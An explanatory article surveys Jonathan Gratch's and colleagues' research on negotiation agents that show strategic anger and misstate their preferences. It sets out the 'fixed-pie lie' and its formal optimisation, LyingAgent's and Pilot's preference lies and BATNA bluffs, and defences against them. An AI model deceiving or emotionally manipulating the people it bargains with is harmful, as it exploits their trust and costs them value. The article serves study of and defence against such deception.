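# Jonathan Gratch's research on emotional expression and deception by negotiation agents

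## What do Gratch and his colleagues study, and how does a person bargain with a computer agent?

Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist long at the University of Southern California (USC), studies emotion in people and in the software that interacts with them. For more than a decade, much of this work has been about negotiation. Gratch and colleagues build computer agents, programs that make offers, send messages and show facial expressions, and have people bargain with them. Some agents act angry, and some misstate what they want. In other experiments, people decide which tricks their own agent may use.

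Gratch earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois in 1995. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' profile, *Jonathan Gratch*, lists two main research subjects, virtual humans and computational models of emotion. Virtual humans are animated characters that converse with a person and react to them. Computational models of emotion are programs that specify how a person's interpretation of a situation produces a feeling. Stacy Marsella worked with Gratch on those models, and the two shared a 2010 award for research on autonomous agents. Gratch announced a move to Vanderbilt University in fall 2026 on a personal web page, *Emotion and Virtual Human Research*.

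Gratch's co-authors on the negotiation papers are a fairly stable group. Celso de Melo and Peter Carnevale worked with him on how an agent's emotional expressions affect the person negotiating with it. Johnathan Mell built the software used in many of the later experiments, and Gale Lucas co-wrote much of the work on trust and deception. Zahra Nazari and Emmanuel Johnson, then doctoral students, worked on lying. Gratch's selection, *A few publications of Jonathan Gratch*, also includes newer papers on dialogue systems and on GPT as a model of emotion, but the agents in the older bargaining experiments mostly follow rules that a researcher wrote by hand.

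### Why build an agent that lies?

Gratch and his colleagues study bargaining with computer agents partly because agents give them more control over experiments. When two people bargain, each reacts to the other at every turn, so it is hard to tell afterwards who caused what. An agent follows the same rules with every participant, and the experimenter can change one rule and leave the others alone. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues (2015) argue in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* that most social science cannot get this degree of control.

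The practical motive for this research is teaching. Business students learn to negotiate largely by role-playing against each other, and a semester course may have room for only a few such exercises. Gratch and colleagues write that these exercises have "something of a blind-leading-the-blind flavor", because neither student knows how to play the part well. An agent can play the same difficult partner as often as a student likes, and it can lie when the lesson requires a dishonest partner. Good (2016), in *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*, a USC press release, quotes Gratch as saying that many people are anxious about negotiating but don't worry about making mistakes with a virtual human. *Towards An Autonomous Agent that Provides Automated Feedback on Students' Negotiation Skills* (Johnson, Gratch and DeVault, 2017) extends the teaching idea towards an agent that tells students how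 they did.

People lie in negotiations, so an agent that bargains with people will meet liars. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016) want such agents to be able to detect liars and perhaps resist them. That requires an exact account of how a clever lie works, which can also serve as instructions for telling one. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch (2016) then tested the account against a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people. One clue that someone is lying is a mismatch between what they say they want and what they are willing to offer.

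### The bargaining task

The experiments on lying and on delegated deception use a game that negotiation researchers call the multi-issue bargaining task. Two sides negotiate over several issues or items at once. Each side earns points for what it gets and knows only its own point values.

Suppose Ana and Ben are closing a café that they ran together and have to divide four tables and four lamps. A table is worth 3 points to Ana and 1 point to Ben. A lamp is worth 1 point to Ana and 3 to Ben. Here are three of the ways they could divide the furniture:

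| Deal | Ana's points | Ben's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes two tables and two lamps | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Ana takes the tables, Ben the lamps | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Ana takes the lamps, Ben the tables | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If Ana and Ben split everything equally, which looks fair, each scores 4 points less than they would by trading. In a trade, each gives up things that matter little to them and gets things that matter a lot. If Ben's values were the same as Ana's, their scores would add up to 16 points however they divided the furniture, so any point Ana gained would come from Ben. Researchers call the original café game integrative, or win-win, and the version with identical values distributive, or zero-sum.

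But Ana cannot see Ben's values. People in this position commonly assume that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own, an error called fixed-pie bias. If Ana and Ben both make this error, each believes they are competing for the tables, and they settle for the even split without learning that they missed a better deal.

Gratch and colleagues had pairs divide crates of records, lamps and a painting that had no value to one of the two players. When both players were human, the one who had no use for the painting still got it 83% of the time, and 73% favoured splitting the objects equally by number. With a virtual human as the partner, those figures fell to 53% and 22%. However, two hidden operators chose the virtual human's lines, following a script that pointed out the difference between how many objects a person gets and what they are worth. The comparison is therefore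 better evidence of the bias towards equal numbers than of any effect of bargaining with a machine. Gratch and colleagues also suggest that people may feel less bound to be fair to a computer.

Ana's position also depends on what happens if the talks fail. A side's BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose a friend has promised Ana some spare furniture, worth 5 points to her, if she and Ben cannot agree. She should then turn down any deal worth less than 5. Ben doesn't know about the friend, so Ana could bluff, which means making a false claim about one's alternatives or limits. If she told him the promised furniture was worth 9 points, even an equal split, at 8, would seem too little for her to accept.

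A concession is the drop in a negotiator's demand from the first offer to the last, measured in that negotiator's own points. If Ana opens by asking for all four tables and three of the lamps, she is demanding 15 points. If her last offer asks for only the tables, she is demanding 12, and her concession is 3 points. The three lamps she gave up are worth 9 points to Ben, so the concessions reported in an experiment don't measure how much the other side gained.

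### Displays, lies and permission

Ana might scowl at Ben's offer in order to influence him, whatever she feels about it. A scowl contains no explicit claim about the furniture or her alternatives, so Ben has no statement he could later prove false. In 2011, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested whether people concede more to an agent that shows anger.

Ana's bluff about the friend is a false statement. She could also lie about her preferences by telling Ben that she, like him, cares most about the lamps. In 2016, Gratch and colleagues studied this tactic, called the fixed-pie lie, in which a negotiator pretends to share the other side's priorities so that an unequal deal looks like an even split. They focused on lies about preferences because a bluff about outside offers often leaves the other party feeling abused, while a person misled about preferences may leave satisfied.

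Ana might instead send an agent to bargain in her place. She is then the principal, the person whose interests are at stake, and the agent is her representative. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) used a questionnaire to study what people would authorise a representative to do. A person may approve of a lie on a questionnaire but balk at telling it, or the reverse, so the results do not necessarily show how people behave when they bargain for themselves.

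### Bargaining on IAGO

Mell and Gratch's platform for such experiments, the Interactive Arbitration Guide Online (IAGO), runs in a web browser. They designed it because existing software mostly served agents that bargain with other agents by quickly exchanging complete offers (Mell and Gratch 2016, *IAGO*). People rarely bargain that way. They settle one item and leave the rest open, hint at what they like, make facial expressions, and go back on what they said.

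A person on IAGO can therefore do more than make offers. They can choose ready-made phrases from a menu, which range from "It is important that we are both happy with an agreement" to "Your offer sucks!", and use buttons to send an expression such as anger or sadness. They can also ask about preferences or state their own, for instance that they like one item more than another or like it best of all. An offer can cover every item or only a few, and accepting a partial offer is not binding. The game ends only when both sides formally accept a division of all the items or when time runs out, usually after ten minutes. If time runs out, each side gets its BATNA.

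The agent appears as a computer-generated face beside the chat. To show anger, it switches to an angry portrait and sends a matching emoticon. IAGO does not try to detect what the person feels, so it receives only the emotional expressions the person chooses to send. The agent's own expressions are whatever its designer or its rules specify, and they need not correspond to any internal state.

Mell and Gratch (2017), in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, describe a typical game in which a person and an agent divide five gold bars, five iron bars, five shipments of bananas and five shipments of spices. For the person, each spice shipment is worth 4 points, each banana shipment 3, each gold bar 2 and each iron bar 1. The agent's values are reversed, from 4 for iron to 1 for spices. Together they score 70 points if each side gets all of the two goods it values most, and 30 if each gets all of the two it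 values least. If they reach no deal, each side gets 4 points, its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

The agent reacts to events, such as a message, an offer, an angry face sent by the person, or ten seconds of silence. Designers sort its reactions into separate policies. A behaviour policy determines which offers it makes and accepts, a message policy determines its words, and an expression policy determines its facial expression.

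The 2017 agents' behaviour policy relies on an estimate of what the person wants, which the program reaches by elimination. Four goods can be ranked in 24 ways, and each time the person states a preference, the program rules out the rankings that contradict it. If no ranking is left, it points out the discrepancy and looks for a statement it can drop to make the rest consistent, starting with the oldest. From the remaining rankings, it picks the one that would earn the agent the most points and uses it until the person says something new. The agent then makes offers that give the person one more of the good they seem to value most and take one more of its own favourite. It accepts an offer that benefits it as long as the person doesn't gain too much more than it does. With four goods, it would accept an offer worth 7 points to itself and 10 to the person, because the gap is less than 4. It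 also applies this test to the overall division of goods so far.

The policies are kept separate so that none of this affects the agent's manners. The agent Pinocchio turns down a poor offer with "I'm sorry, but I don't think that offer is fair to me" and a sad face. Grumpy uses the same rules for offers, but answers "That's not fair" and looks angry. In people, rudeness and greed often occur together, so an observer who sees a rude negotiator do well cannot tell whether the rudeness or the greed helped. On IAGO, an experimenter can pair polite words with tough offers, or rude words with fair ones. Mell and colleagues did this in 2020, and they call the two dimensions an agent's "words" and its "deeds".

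Researchers can use the same method to study other parts of an agent's behavior. Mell and Gratch compared agents that answered direct questions about their preferences with agents that revealed a preference only after the person had revealed one. Neither kind lied, and both used the same rules for offers. People sent the secretive agents more messages, but pairs that included a secretive agent earned fewer points in total, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more of them ran out of time without a deal.

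Mell and Gratch keep the agent's rule for making offers constant, but the offers can still vary because the rule responds to what the person does. If a rude message makes someone hold back information or bid lower, the agent's next offers will change too. The experiment can still show that tone affected the result, but the effect may have come through those later offers.

### Who takes part

Most of the evidence comes from short, single negotiations by students or paid online participants, who play for points or lottery tickets. The 196 people in the 2017 study came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Mell and Gratch paid them a fee near the going rate and gave them one ticket per point in a draw for $10 bonuses. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition on IAGO for agents from several universities,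 in which each agent faced 25 people recruited in the same way. Both studies included only US residents so that cultural differences would not affect the results.

Because people are assigned to agents at random, a design like that of the 2017 study is good at showing that the agent's conduct caused a difference. It is a much weaker guide to how large the difference would be in a house sale or a pay negotiation, where people prepare, have real money at stake and often know each other. Bad conduct also has fewer consequences in a single game, because someone who realises afterwards that the agent misled them has no later deal to refuse.

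## Do people concede more to an agent that shows anger?

In negotiations between people, people often concede more to someone who shows anger. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead found this in *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004). Their participants bargained with a computer program that they believed was another participant. They thought they were reading the opponent's private comments on their offers without the opponent's knowledge. The comments, shown in rounds 1, 3 and 5, were all angry, all happy or all neutral. Participants conceded more to the angry opponent than to the neutral one, and less to the happy one.

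Van Kleef and colleagues explain this by proposing that people use the other side's emotions to infer its limit, the least it will accept. Someone who is angry about an offer seems to have a high limit, so people concede to avoid ending up with no deal, whereas they hold firm against someone who is happy and seems to have a low limit.

The cover story gave participants little reason to suspect an act, since they thought the opponent didn't know anyone was reading. An agent that openly shows anger to a person who knows it is a program lacks that advantage.

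### The phone sale

In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) tested whether people still concede more to an angry negotiator when they know it is a computer. They recruited 150 students at USC's business school and told them they would negotiate with computer agents. Each student was selling mobile phones and had to settle the price, the warranty period and the length of the service contract. Each issue had nine levels. The best price was worth 400 points to the student, the best warranty 120 and the best service contract 240, so a perfect deal earned 760. Points improved a student's chances in a $100 lottery, and a student who reached no deal got none. The negotiation stopped after round 6, but the students didn't know that in advance.

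The agent made every student the same six offers, which rose in value to the student from 110 points in the first to 285 in the last. After the student's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the agent reacted, either in typed text or with an animated face. The angry text agent opened with "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off", and the neutral one with "Here is my counter-offer". The reaction came three seconds after the student's offer, so that students would think it was about the offer. Earlier work on people had found that anger draws concessions only when it is about the offer, not the person.

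The measure was the student's concession, the drop in points from the first demand to the last. Each level above the first is worth 50 points on price, 15 on warranty and 30 on service. A student who opens by demanding level 8 on everything is asking for 350 + 105 + 210 = 665 points. If the last demand is level 5 on price and level 9 on the other two, it is worth 200 + 120 + 240 = 560. The concession is 105 points, even though the student asked for more on warranty and service.

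These were the average concessions, in points:

| Agent's expression | Text | Face | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 179.7 | 127.8 | 150.6 |
| Neutral | 110.8 | 90.8 | 99.7 |
| Happy | 43.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

Students conceded about 102 points more to angry agents than to happy ones, a statistically significant difference (p < .01) equal to roughly two steps on price, or $10 a phone. A designer deciding whether to add anger needs to know whether it works better than a neutral expression, and the evidence for that is weak. Students conceded 51 points more to angry agents than to neutral ones (p = .159), and the gap between neutral and happy agents had p = .157. If expression made no difference, gaps this large would still occur about one time in six. De Melo and colleagues call them clear trends.

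The gap may be small partly because the neutral agents did not seem neutral to the students. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the neutral agents' anger at about 3.8, compared with 5.1 for the angry agents and between 2.4 and 3.0 for the happy ones. A program that makes stingy offers may look a little annoyed even with a blank face.

The choice of whom to exclude may also have affected the results. De Melo and colleagues left out 24 students who reached a deal before round 6, following the rule in the earlier studies and arguing that such people weren't taking the task seriously. But most people who settle early have already seen the agent react, so its emotion may have influenced who was excluded. They may also be the people who conceded most. A student who accepted the agent's second offer, for example, settled for 140 points. Leaving these students out hides part of anger's effect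 if anger made more people give in early, but could exaggerate the difference if happy agents had more early deals. Each of the six groups started with 24 to 27 students, but after the exclusions the happy text group still had 24 while the happy face group had 16.

### Reading an emotion backwards

Van Kleef's explanation assumes that people can infer a negotiator's limit from an angry expression. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, describe how they might do it. They start from appraisal theories, which hold that emotions arise when people compare events with their own goals. In these theories, an outcome that suits someone's goals leads to joy, and one that doesn't leads to sadness. A bad outcome leads to anger if someone else is to blame and regret if it is the person's own fault.

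In appraisal, therefore, an event and a mental state together produce an emotion. An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can work back to the mental state. De Melo and colleagues call this reverse appraisal.

Suppose that Ana, dividing the café's furniture with Ben, asks for all the tables and three of the four lamps, and Ben scowls. She can infer, without much surprise, that the offer is bad for him and that he blames her for it. If she instead offers him all the lamps and two of the tables and he still scowls, either he wants far more than she thought or he is faking his anger. A smile after the generous offer suggests that a deal is close, but after the greedy one it suggests that Ben would settle for very little, so Ana has no reason to improve her offer.

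The 2014 experiments tested this in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, who opened by defecting and then copied the person's previous move. One version of Ethan smiled after both had cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the person. The other swapped these two expressions. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second, although both played by the same rule.

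If people respond to the information in a face, a sentence with the same information should work as well. In the second experiment, 926 people recruited online imagined a first round with Ethan and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely he was to cooperate next. When he had exploited them and showed no reaction, the average was 3.2. A regretful face raised it to 4.6, and the sentence "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" raised it to 5.0. Joy after exploiting them made no difference to their expectations, which were already low.

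In a third experiment, 145 students reported what they believed Ethan thought of the outcome just before they chose their next move. Their answers accounted statistically for much of the effect of his expressions. However, the question may have prompted them to reason this way. De Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that the game may suit reverse appraisal unusually well, since everyone knows what each outcome means for each player. In other situations, people may simply catch the other side's mood.

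None of these experiments measured concessions, and their results on anger don't show how to get them. In the fourth, 1,256 people imagined various outcomes and reactions. When they imagined that they had exploited Ethan and he looked angry, they expected him to cooperate less, mainly because they thought he blamed them. People may concede to a negotiator who seems hard to please so that the talks don't collapse, but in a prisoner's dilemma they have a reason to defect first if their opponent seems about to defect.

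### When the anger makes no difference

Reverse appraisal implies that an emotion that adds no information should have no effect. Antos, De Melo and colleagues (2011) use this idea to explain an unexpected result in *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*. In their study, 88 people each played twelve negotiations, dividing gold, silver, bronze and iron coins with a series of agents. The agents used four bargaining strategies, including a "selfish" one that offered the person a single coin each round and a "tit-for-tat" one that gave back slightly less than it got. Some agents had no face, some had a blank one, some always smiled, some always looked angry, and some smiled or looked angry depending on the offer.

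How fast people conceded from one round to the next depended strongly on the agent's strategy and hardly at all on its facial expressions. Antos and colleagues suggest that the strategies were so predictable that the expressions gave people no further useful information. Predictability can't fully explain the result, because the phone-buying agent also followed a script. But the students in the phone sale met their agent only once, after a short tutorial, while people who played twelve games had plenty of time to learn that they could ignore the agent's expressions.

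The faces did affect whom people chose to deal with again. After every three games, people picked one of the three agents for a trust game, in which they could give the agent some of their winnings and it would triple them, then return a share. People chose the angry agent more often than the smiling one, by 25 percentage points, when all three had been selfish, and preferred the smiling one by the same margin when all three had played tit-for-tat. They seem to have favoured agents whose expressions matched how they played. But the expressions did not affect how much people handed over, so this is evidence about which partner people choose more than about how much they trust it.

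The effect of anger also depends on whether people believe a human controls the character. In *Humans vs. Computers* (2014), de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale showed people the same animated characters with the same expressions, but told some that a human controlled the character and others that a computer did. In a social dilemma, the expressions influenced both groups, but had a stronger effect on people who believed they faced a human. In a negotiation, people who believed they faced a human conceded considerably more to an angry character than to a neutral one, while anger made almost no difference to people who believed they faced a computer. This counts against the conclusion de Melo and colleagues drew in 2011, that the effect carries over to computer agents, though it fits their own data, which gave only weak evidence that people concede more to angry agents than to neutral ones.

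Research on people has found other limits. Negotiators with more power than their opponent do not lower their demands when that opponent gets angry. *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) found that people demanded more from an opponent whose anger looked fake, because they trusted that opponent less. People who know that a designer chose an agent's reactions have reason to suspect that its anger is fake too.

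The effect of anger over repeated negotiations is less clear. Van Kleef and De Dreu had people negotiate twice with the same opponent, who was angry only the first time. People still conceded in the second negotiation, apparently because they saw the opponent as tough. But they had to negotiate again, and de Melo and colleagues point out that people might walk away from an angry agent if they can.

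### Grumpy's lead

Mell and Gratch's 2017 study seems at first to offer stronger support for anger. Its two "nasty" agents, including Grumpy, finished ahead of their human partners more often than the two "nice" ones, including Pinocchio. The nasty agents' average lead was also larger, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Pinocchio was the only one of the four agents to finish behind its human partners on average.

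However, an agent's lead in points doesn't show that the person conceded, because the lead grows whenever the person ends up with less, even if the agent gains nothing. Outright wins were also rare. In the study of 196 people, the four agents together won 30 times and lost 26 times.

The study also can't separate the effect of anger from that of rudeness, because the nasty agents' angry faces came with curt messages. It had no neutral agent for comparison, and the nice agents' sad faces can't serve as a baseline because people also tend to concede to an opponent who seems disappointed or worried. When Mell and colleagues varied tone and toughness separately in 2020, the nasty agents earned no more points than the nice ones.

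### Anger in disputes

Gratch's more recent work studies disputes, where anger tends to do harm. A car buyer can go to another dealer, so a dealer's anger mainly signals how far the price can move. In a dispute, the two sides are already tied together by something that went wrong, and anger is more likely to come across as an accusation. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of such disputes with 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries. A buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew says the wrong one arrived. The seller says it was the right one and that all sales are final. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue by text chat over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

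About 18% of these disputes ended with someone walking away, although this usually cost both sides money. Someone walked away from only 3.5% of the chats in a similar collection, in which campers divided food, water and firewood.

Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, used the language model GPT-4o to rate the emotion in each message of 2,025 disputes between people. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. In disputes that ended without agreement, sellers answered anger with anger and both sides escalated. In those that ended in agreement, sellers mostly stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded. These sellers also showed more compassion at the start, and buyers returned it. The study did not assign sellers to be calm or angry, so some may have lost their tempers because their buyers would never have settled.

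The ratings also predicted how people felt afterwards. For buyers, they explained almost half of the variation in how fair the process seemed and how people felt about the other side. Expressed emotion predicted satisfaction much less well in the campsite chats, which Chawla, Clever and colleagues had studied earlier in *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021). All of this work measures agreement or satisfaction, not concessions. The KODIS collection includes several hundred disputes in which the other side was GPT-4, but both analyses of emotion cover only pairs of people. They suggest where anger might backfire but don't test how people respond to an angry agent.

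### Anger on request

The phone-buying agent had three angry sentences and one angry face. A developer can now ask a language model to be angry throughout a conversation. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), which Gratch co-authored, compared ways of doing this in four models. Putting instructions and examples in the prompt was the most reliable method. In one model, up to 87% of the texts it produced showed the intended emotion. Another method adds a numerical pattern associated with an emotion to the model's internal activity as it writes. This gives finer control over intensity, but adding too much of the pattern makes the text incoherent.

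Steering a model's emotion also changed its other behaviour. Anger made one model's language more toxic but made it better at protecting private information. Joy made the same model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not test whether people concede to a steered model, but they recommend telling users when such steering is active and getting their consent if the purpose is to persuade them.

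Two studies by other researchers measure concessions, but neither shows how people respond to an angry agent. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), language models bargained with each other. Angry buyers drew larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers got smaller concessions and the most deals. The average concession can therefore make anger look profitable even when most talks fail. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 people negotiated with a robot that read their faces and adjusted its demands. People conceded faster when the robot kept adapting to their particular expressions, but the robot was responding to their emotions, not using its own as a tactic.

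A language model instructed to be angry may also make different offers or walk away sooner. A researcher repeating the 2011 experiment with one would have to script its offers separately, as de Melo and colleagues did.

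## Can an agent misstate what it wants and still seem fair?

Lying about preferences can change which deals seem fair to the other side. Gratch and colleagues illustrate this with a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. The man values every piece of fruit at $5. The woman values each apple at $10 and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him one apple and all the oranges, so each gets $20 of value.

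Suppose the woman instead says she values all fruit equally, as he does, and asks for the three apples. The man gets three oranges, worth $15 to him, and assumes her apples are worth $15 to her, when they are actually worth $30. The lie costs him $5 and earns her $10.

### Choosing the best lie

Gratch and colleagues call the general problem the misrepresentation game. A player has to learn the other side's preferences without revealing their own, and then claim false preferences that earn the player as much as possible. The deal must still look fair to the other side, meaning that both sides seem to gain equally, and efficient, meaning that no other deal seems to help one side without hurting the other.

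Suppose there are N issues, with Lᵢ units of issue i to divide. A unit of issue i is really worth aᵢ to the liar, who claims that it is worth fᵢ. It is worth bᵢ to the opponent. The liar gets xᵢ units and the opponent gets yᵢ. The liar chooses the claims fᵢ to maximise

Σ aᵢxᵢ

where the deal is the one that maximises Σ fᵢxᵢ subject to

Σ fᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ, and xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every issue.

The values a liar claims to have determine which deal looks fair, but how much it gains from that deal depends on its true values. The liar therefore searches for the claims that make the deal it gains most from look fair.

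The model assumes that values are ranks, so with three issues each side values one at 3 points a unit, one at 2 and one at 1. A liar can misstate the order but can't claim to need a bigger share because it gets less out of everything. Values also add up across issues, which rules out claims such as "I get a bonus if I get all three apples". The model assumes that the opponent tells the truth and that both sides get nothing without a deal. The example with apples and oranges illustrates the tactic but doesn't fit the formal model, because the man values both fruits equally.

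Nguyen, who worked with Gratch on the mathematics, proved that if every issue has the same number of units, the best lie is to claim exactly the opponent's priorities, which is called the fixed-pie lie. Suppose two negotiators are dividing one pear, one banana and one apple, worth 3, 2 and 1 points to the liar and 1, 2 and 3 to the opponent. If both were honest, each would take their favorite fruit and half the banana, for 4 points each. A liar who claims to share the opponent's priorities can instead offer the apple and keep the pear and banana. The opponent would think each side gets 3 points, but the liar gets 5.

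Copying the opponent's stated priorities works because it makes the total look fixed. The opponent can't expect more than half, and the liar can choose which half to keep. The lie also confirms what people with a fixed-pie bias already believe, which is that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

Gratch and colleagues calculated the outcome for all 14,400 combinations of rankings in a five-issue negotiation. When the issues could be divided freely, a liar always did better than an honest negotiator, unless both sides had the same priorities. The opponent always got 7.5 of a possible 15 points. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, a liar sometimes did no better than an honest negotiator, but never did worse.

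### Learning what to copy

These results assume that the liar already knows the opponent's priorities. An agent that doesn't know them first asks the person to compare two items at a time, because people find this easier than putting numbers on what they want. As on IAGO, each answer rules out some rankings. If someone prefers apples to bananas, three rankings of apples, bananas and pears remain. An offer of one apple would look fair under two of them, but not if the person likes pears best. The agent chooses questions that reduce its regret, meaning the most it could lose by guessing wrong. When that loss is small enough, it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

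People who answer an agent's questions expect to learn something in return, and an early lie can trap the agent. Suppose it claims to like apples best, although it likes them least, and then learns that the person likes them least too. It now has to accept apples it doesn't want or admit that it lied. An agent using the fixed-pie lie avoids this by waiting for the person to state each preference and then claiming to share it. But this commits it to lying from the first question, even if honesty later turns out to get better results.

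Gratch and colleagues compared the fixed-pie lie with two other methods in a simulation with five issues and opposite priorities. One agent made whichever statement was least useful to its opponent, and another was honest and as helpful as possible. The simulated opponent told the truth and accepted only offers that looked fair given what the agent had said. After a few questions, both manipulative agents earned more than the honest one. With more questions, the honest agent sometimes earned the most. The fixed-pie lie did best once the agent had learned the opponent's full ranking, which takes at most ten questions.

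### Do people accept the deal?

Gratch and colleagues then asked 75 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk, to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Each person read a dialogue with a hypothetical opponent and rated the opponent's offer on a scale from 1 to 5. In the dialogue, the opponent either copied the person's preferences, stated its real ones, or asked questions without revealing anything. The offer was the same for everyone.

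| What the opponent revealed | Accepted | Fairness | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False preferences (fixed-pie lie) | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The lie significantly increased acceptance and perceived fairness compared with either alternative. The differences in satisfaction were only trends, and trust hardly differed. Each group had about 25 people, so the gap between 88% and 58% is about eight people.

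The honest opponent made the same unequal offer as the liar, but people could see that the two sides wanted different things and that the opponent was keeping most of the benefit. The study shows that a lie can hide a greedy offer. It does not compare lying with making a fair offer honestly, which people might have accepted just as often. The participants had nothing at stake and only judged a written dialogue, although Good's press release describes them as bargaining with a computer.

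Lying could still be more profitable than dealing fairly. With the values in the apples and oranges example, a liar whose $30 deal was acceptable to 88% of people would earn more than $26 on average, while an honest negotiator would get at most $20 from a fair split.

In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017) tested the lie in live negotiations on IAGO. The lying agent won more points and still seemed fair and honest. In a second study, they examined how far such agents could push for more. The agents gained a lot in the short term but left people unhappy with the outcome.

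Nazari also entered LyingAgent in the 2017 competition on IAGO, where it scored the most points. The agent combined the fixed-pie lie with a friendly manner and earned 9.64 points more on average than Pinocchio, the polite baseline agent. Its deals were close to a 70/30 split. The runner-up, Cena, relied on aggressive statements and negative emotions. It beat Pinocchio by 6.86 points, which was not significantly less than LyingAgent's lead.

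People generally liked the competition's agents less when they took a larger share of the points, but Mell and colleagues found no such penalty for LyingAgent. LyingAgent scored much worse when it made many offers to people who had told it little about their preferences. That analysis used results from only 21 people, and the agents differed in much more than whether they lied.

The model's restrictive assumptions do not necessarily hold in the face-to-face negotiations between people that Nazari and Gratch analysed. *Effect of Misrepresentation over Human-Agent Repeated Negotiations* (Yoshioka and Fujita, 2021) summarises the results. Where a win-win deal was possible, liars earned significantly more than honest negotiators, and 88% of the lies were fixed-pie lies. Partners rated these liars about as honest as truthful negotiators. Where interests were opposed, liars earned no more than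 others, and their partners rated them as less honest. These comparisons can't show how much of the advantage came from lying, since the liars may also have been tougher or more skilful negotiators.

### How to catch a liar

Gratch and colleagues suggest testing a claim with a reversed counteroffer. The man could propose that he take all the apples and the woman all the oranges. He gets $15 either way, and if she really valued all fruit equally, she would not mind the swap either. In fact it would leave her with nothing instead of $30, so she must either accept that loss or go back on what she said.

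Another defence is to compare someone's offers with their stated preferences. In the face-to-face negotiations, liars' offers matched their stated rankings less closely than honest negotiators' offers did. Beginners most need to notice this mismatch, but Johnson and Gratch write in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* that beginners focus on explicit statements and discount what the other side's offers reveal.

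Gratch and colleagues suggest that negotiators might also protect themselves by publicising a false set of preferences before any offers arrive, much as a car maker publishes list prices, so that an opponent has less true information to exploit. If a company's agent copies each customer's priorities, customers can discover that its claims vary by comparing what they were told.

Lies are also easier to notice when people face the same agent repeatedly. Yoshioka and Fujita had people play three negotiations in a row with each of several agents on IAGO. Some agents used the full fixed-pie lie, and one lied only about its favourite item, claiming it was the same as the person's. The lying agents also based their facial expressions on their false preferences, showing sadness, then anger, then disgust as an offer became worse by those preferences.

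The lying agents scored higher on average than the honest agent, but not significantly, and people were more likely to suspect them of lying. People became suspicious when an agent accepted a deal that should have been bad for it, or refused to split evenly the item that both sides supposedly wanted most. However, each person played 30 negotiations and had to rate whether the agent seemed to be lying after every three. That gave them more practice and more reason for suspicion than most people have.

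The model's assumption that opponents tell the truth is also doubtful. Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, found that about a quarter of 82 people lied while negotiating on IAGO. Of those who declined to share their webcam video, 39% lied, compared with 17% of those who agreed. People who lied scored about four points more, after accounting for whether they shared their video. An agent that copies a person's stated priorities could therefore copy false ones.

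### Bluffs, favours and being liked

Deceiving someone may hurt an agent more when it has to negotiate with them again. From 2018, the competition on IAGO had each person negotiate three times with the same agent. In *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*, Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019) report that people liked agents less the further ahead the agents finished. The measure of likeability combined how satisfied people were with the deal, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate with it again. This effect disappeared when the two sides had failed to find a deal that increased their combined points. Mell and colleagues suggest that people in these cases may not realise they are losing, or may mind an unequal share less when there was no extra value for the agent to take.

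The 2018 winner, Equalist, took advantage of this without relying on a lie about its preferences. It gave people a good deal in the first negotiation, asked for one in return in the second, and bargained hard in the third. Its average score rose from 24.5 points in the first negotiation to 36.1 in the second. Its total was 89.72, compared with 72.82 for Pinocchio. People may have felt obliged to return the favour without keeping track of its size.

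Pilot, the 2020 winner, combined favours with a bluff. *Pilot* (Chawla and Lucas, 2020) describes how the agent encouraged people to reveal their preferences before it discussed offers. It answered truthfully if they asked about its own, but volunteered nothing. If someone asked about its BATNA, it multiplied the true figure by 1.5, so an agent with a BATNA of 4 points would claim 6. If the person then offered a deal worth 5 to the agent, it would have to turn down a profitable deal or accept less than it had claimed it could get elsewhere. The person could notice that contradiction only if they knew what the deal was worth to the agent.

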